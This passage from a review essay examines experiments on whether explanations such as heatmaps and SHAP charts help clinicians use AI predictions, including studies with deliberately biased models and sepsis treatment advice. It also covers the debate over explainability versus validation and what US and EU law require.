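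Wood-Doughty and colleagues later replaced the physician with a classifier. It labeled 65 of 99 snippets from their linear imitation of the network as informative, compared with 48 for the network's own attention. When they allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the 95% range for the linear model was 39 to 59, which excludes 65. They attribute this discrepancy to the classifier's poorly calibrated probabilities. The ranges for the two methods also overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence even about how plausible the explanations are.

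Recent studies still rely on ratings. Zhao, Hu and Fang (2026), in *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification*, acknowledge that attention can mislead, so they had experts review whether the highlighted patterns were informative or merely plausible. That is the right distinction, but experts can't tell informative patterns from merely plausible ones by looking at the highlights.

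In medical imaging, the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* judged only eight studies, about 16% of those it covered, to have a low risk of bias. One of the eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trust. Another randomly assigned 118 people to different kinds of explanation. The participants, who were not medical experts, preferred counterfactuals, which show how the input would have to change to alter the prediction.

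Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, complain that evaluations often check only whether explanations are plausible. They suggest giving cancer specialists randomised case descriptions with and without explanations, then measuring how their treatment recommendations change.

### What a fair experiment needs

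An experiment in which the model's advice is always correct can't show whether an explanation improves doctors' judgement or only makes them agree with the model more often. Suppose that in 10 of every 100 cases, an explanation persuades doctors to accept a yes-or-no diagnosis they would otherwise have rejected. Their accuracy rises by ten percentage points if the model is right in all ten cases and falls by ten points if it is wrong in all ten.

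*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* bases its reported gain in accuracy on cases in which the advice was always correct. The researchers acknowledge that incorrect advice could have a different effect and recommend testing it.

A fair experiment also has to compare advice with an explanation to the same advice without one. In a study covered by the imaging review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only stage, readers could have attributed the whole improvement to the explanation, although 5.2 of the 6 percentage points came from the prediction.

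### When the model is biased

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) that met both conditions. In it, 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read real cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The explanations were heatmaps on chest X-rays rather than lists of codes.

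Each participant judged two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. In three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model, such as one that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. About half the participants saw heatmaps with the predictions. Without AI, average accuracy was 73%.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
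|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The standard model improved decisions both without heatmaps (95% interval 0.5 to 5.2 points) and with them (2.0 to 6.9 points). These intervals overlap heavily, so the extra 1.5 points with heatmaps may be due to chance.

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard model. Heatmaps reduced the loss by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made the loss slightly worse or prevented more than half of it.

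This happened even though some of the heatmaps showed signs of the bias. For patients over 80, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. To benefit, a clinician had to notice this, realise that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and discount its prediction. Jabbour says this is difficult partly because clinicians have to understand what an explanation means.

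A list of codes might make some errors easier to spot, because "Age 84" with a large positive score is much clearer than a red patch over a bone. But a doctor might also find that score reasonable, since pneumonia is more common in old age. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives an example that could easily arise in coded records. If doctors underdiagnose heart failure in women, a model may learn that being female lowers the risk. A doctor who saw "female" with a negative score might then accept it as a fact about the disease.

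### Replacing the explanation with a faulty one

Researchers can also test whether clinicians use an explanation by changing it while keeping the prediction the same. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tests insulin doses this way. In ten cases, clinicians chose a dose on their own, then saw the model's dose, and finally saw that dose with a faulty explanation. The researchers made the faulty explanations by shuffling the features and their contributions, without telling the clinicians. Experts checked that no shuffled item matched a rare but plausible clinical situation.

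If a faulty explanation helped as much as a correct one, the benefit could not come from the explanation's content. It might come instead from the impression that the model had reasons. Comparing faulty and correct explanations is therefore more informative than only comparing an explanation with none. But ten cases are few, and the expert check removed the subtle errors that would be hardest to catch. The outcome measure also combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so the score can improve even if the dose is no more accurate.

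### Advice on treating sepsis

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied decisions about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often disagree about how to treat it. The 24 participants worked in intensive care at one American hospital system. The study used a model that sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs, laboratory values and other data. For each group, the model recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors.

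Each clinician decided how to treat four real patients from MIMIC-IV while thinking aloud. They received no advice for the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart of the five most influential variables. For the fourth, they saw a recommendation and a chart that ranked five possible treatments and showed how often doctors had chosen each.

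In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with text alone, and said it improved their confidence more, by 1.08 points. The chart would have looked like a clear success from these ratings alone, but clinicians chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% when they had no advice.

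The behavioural result also has limits. Each percentage comes from only 24 decisions (42% is ten of them), so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The doctors always saw the versions in the same order, so growing familiarity with the tool may have raised the later ratings. Nobody knows which treatments were best, so the study measures agreement with the model, not accuracy. For two of the four patients, most of the senior doctors who decided without advice chose the same treatment as the model, so agreement in these cases doesn't show that the model's advice changed anyone's decision.

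The recordings are more informative than the percentages. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, three either followed it completely or rejected it each time, and two always accepted at least part of it. The other twelve negotiated. One, for example, didn't object to a small dose of a vasopressor but preferred to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids failed. A count of agreement would record this as a rejection.

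Another flaw in the SHAP chart was that it explained only why a patient belonged to a particular group, using a separate classifier that the researchers had trained to predict membership. It left out the most important step, which was why the model recommended a certain treatment for that group. One clinician asked why a low blood urea level should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, found no answer in the chart and rejected the advice. Clinicians still gave higher ratings to advice that came with this explanation.

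Clinicians also rated the cases as harder when they saw the ranked treatments than when they had no AI, by 1.08 points on the seven-point scale. One reported spending extra mental energy guessing where the recommendations came from. Eleven said they would want to examine the patient, for instance with an ultrasound or by raising the legs to see how the circulation responded. The model did not have this information, and a better explanation of its output would not have provided it.

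None of these experiments used a model that reads years of diagnosis and drug codes. The model in Sivaraman and colleagues' study comes closest because it uses hospital records, but its input is mainly recent measurements. The hip-replacement study used coded histories but only collected clinicians' opinions.

### Should hospitals show explanations at all?

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explainable AI offers false hope to clinicians treating individual patients, because current methods fail in too many ways to assure a doctor that a particular prediction is sound. They recommended that hospitals rely instead on thorough validation, which means testing the model on patients it has not seen, including patients at other hospitals. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

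Babic and colleagues made a related argument the same year. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they object that the original model still makes the decision, while the explanation is a story constructed afterwards. They argue that users think they understand the model better when they don't, which they call "ersatz understanding". The sepsis study fits this description well, because clinicians found the advice more useful when it came with a chart, even though the chart could not show why the model had recommended it.

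In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), Cinà, Röber and colleagues accept some of the concerns but defend explanations as a safeguard against losing control of AI systems. They argue that rigorous clinical validation cannot prevent this by itself. Their position is more moderate than in the 2022 preprint, which described the field as "our main tool against loss of control", while the published article calls it "a useful tool".

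Validation may not be enough if a hospital moves its routine blood tests to 4 am. A model that passed every validation test on last year's patients could still raise false alarms after the change. Repeating the validation would eventually reveal the problem, but only once the hospital had collected enough new outcomes. A faithful explanation could reveal it on the first morning, if someone noticed that the hour of the blood test was causing the alarms.

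The disagreement therefore depends partly on who is examining the explanations. Jabbour's experiment supports Ghassemi and colleagues' doubts about a busy clinician with one patient, at least for heatmaps. It did not test whether an engineer who examined hundreds of explanations would find the bias, but an engineer seems much more likely to find it. If the heatmaps highlighted the same irrelevant bones in every patient over 80, the pattern would be hard to miss.

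Brankovic and colleagues (2024) also seem to take a middle position, since they subtitled their benchmark of popular explanation methods for clinical models "Untrustworthy but could be useful". Fan and colleagues criticise that benchmark for focusing on older methods and not releasing its code. In their own removal tests, some methods reliably beat random rankings, which weakens the case for calling all explanations untrustworthy. But a faithful explanation can still fail to help, as the highlighted bones did.

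### Models simple enough to read

Others would avoid the problem by using models that people can read directly, which need no separate explanation. Wood-Doughty and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that if we can't be certain an explanation is faithful, we can't know whether to trust the explanation or the model. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model is the standard example of a readable model, because its developers could see the dangerous asthma rule and remove it.

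Wood-Doughty and colleagues reply that explanations don't need to be perfectly faithful. They would measure how closely a simple model imitates the network, then decide whether the match is good enough for the purpose. If explaining decisions matters more than accuracy, a hospital could use the simple model instead of the network.

How much accuracy a simpler model would lose depends on the task. In Mullenbach and colleagues' study, 71% of CAML's eight most confident codes for each summary were correct, compared with 54% for logistic regression. In Wood-Doughty and colleagues' study, the figure was 48% for the linear imitation and 70% for the network it imitated. On this task, the simpler models would suggest many more wrong codes.

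Simpler models can predict disease from coded records as accurately as deep ones. *A Simple and Interpretable Predictive Model for Healthcare* compares RETAIN and Dipole, two attention models, with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. XGBoost received only the patient's age, sex and the number of times each code occurred over 24 months, without dates, and had to predict a first diagnosis three months later. After tuning, it had a higher AUC than both attention models for diabetes, heart failure and kidney failure.

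On a second measure, the share of future cases found among the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, XGBoost led by about one percentage point or less. These figures are also doubtful, because for diabetes every model found between 29% and 31% of cases, which is what a random ranking would achieve. The comparison still supports the modest conclusion that a new attention model should have to beat well-tuned trees before anyone credits its complexity with better predictions.

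But XGBoost is simple only compared with a neural network. The tuned heart-failure model contains 7,059 trees, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers use SHAP to explain its predictions for individual patients. These explanations raise the same questions about faithfulness and stability that readable models were supposed to avoid. A logistic regression with a coefficient for each of 50,000 words is also hard to read, even though it is easy to calculate.

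The researchers' example of an explanation also shows a problem with their task. The model gave one patient a 98% chance of a first diabetes diagnosis, partly because the patient had a prescription for diabetes testing supplies. A patient with these supplies very probably had diabetes already, or at least had a doctor who suspected it. The example is more useful as a warning about leakage than as the demonstration of interpretability the researchers intended. A developer who noticed the leakage could remove such prescriptions and test the model again.

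### What the law asks for

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from US medical-device rules. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. According to the University of Michigan, the US Food and Drug Administration has also issued guidance that calls on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable.

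The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

Neither of these laws requires a justification for every automated decision, although Fan and colleagues write that regulations do. The laws also don't prescribe a particular method, such as SHAP or attention.

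A short points score easily meets the American condition, because a doctor can check each item against the patient's record and redo the sum. It is less clear what the condition requires of a deep network. A SHAP chart lets a doctor check whether the listed codes are in the record and make medical sense, but not whether the network combined them sensibly, so a doctor who reviews the chart may still be relying on the network.

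The condition also assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will catch its errors. Jabbour's experiment directly tested that assumption, and the heatmaps did not reliably help clinicians catch errors. However, the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. It can cover software that reads coded records, so experiments with deliberately biased models would be most relevant to the law there.
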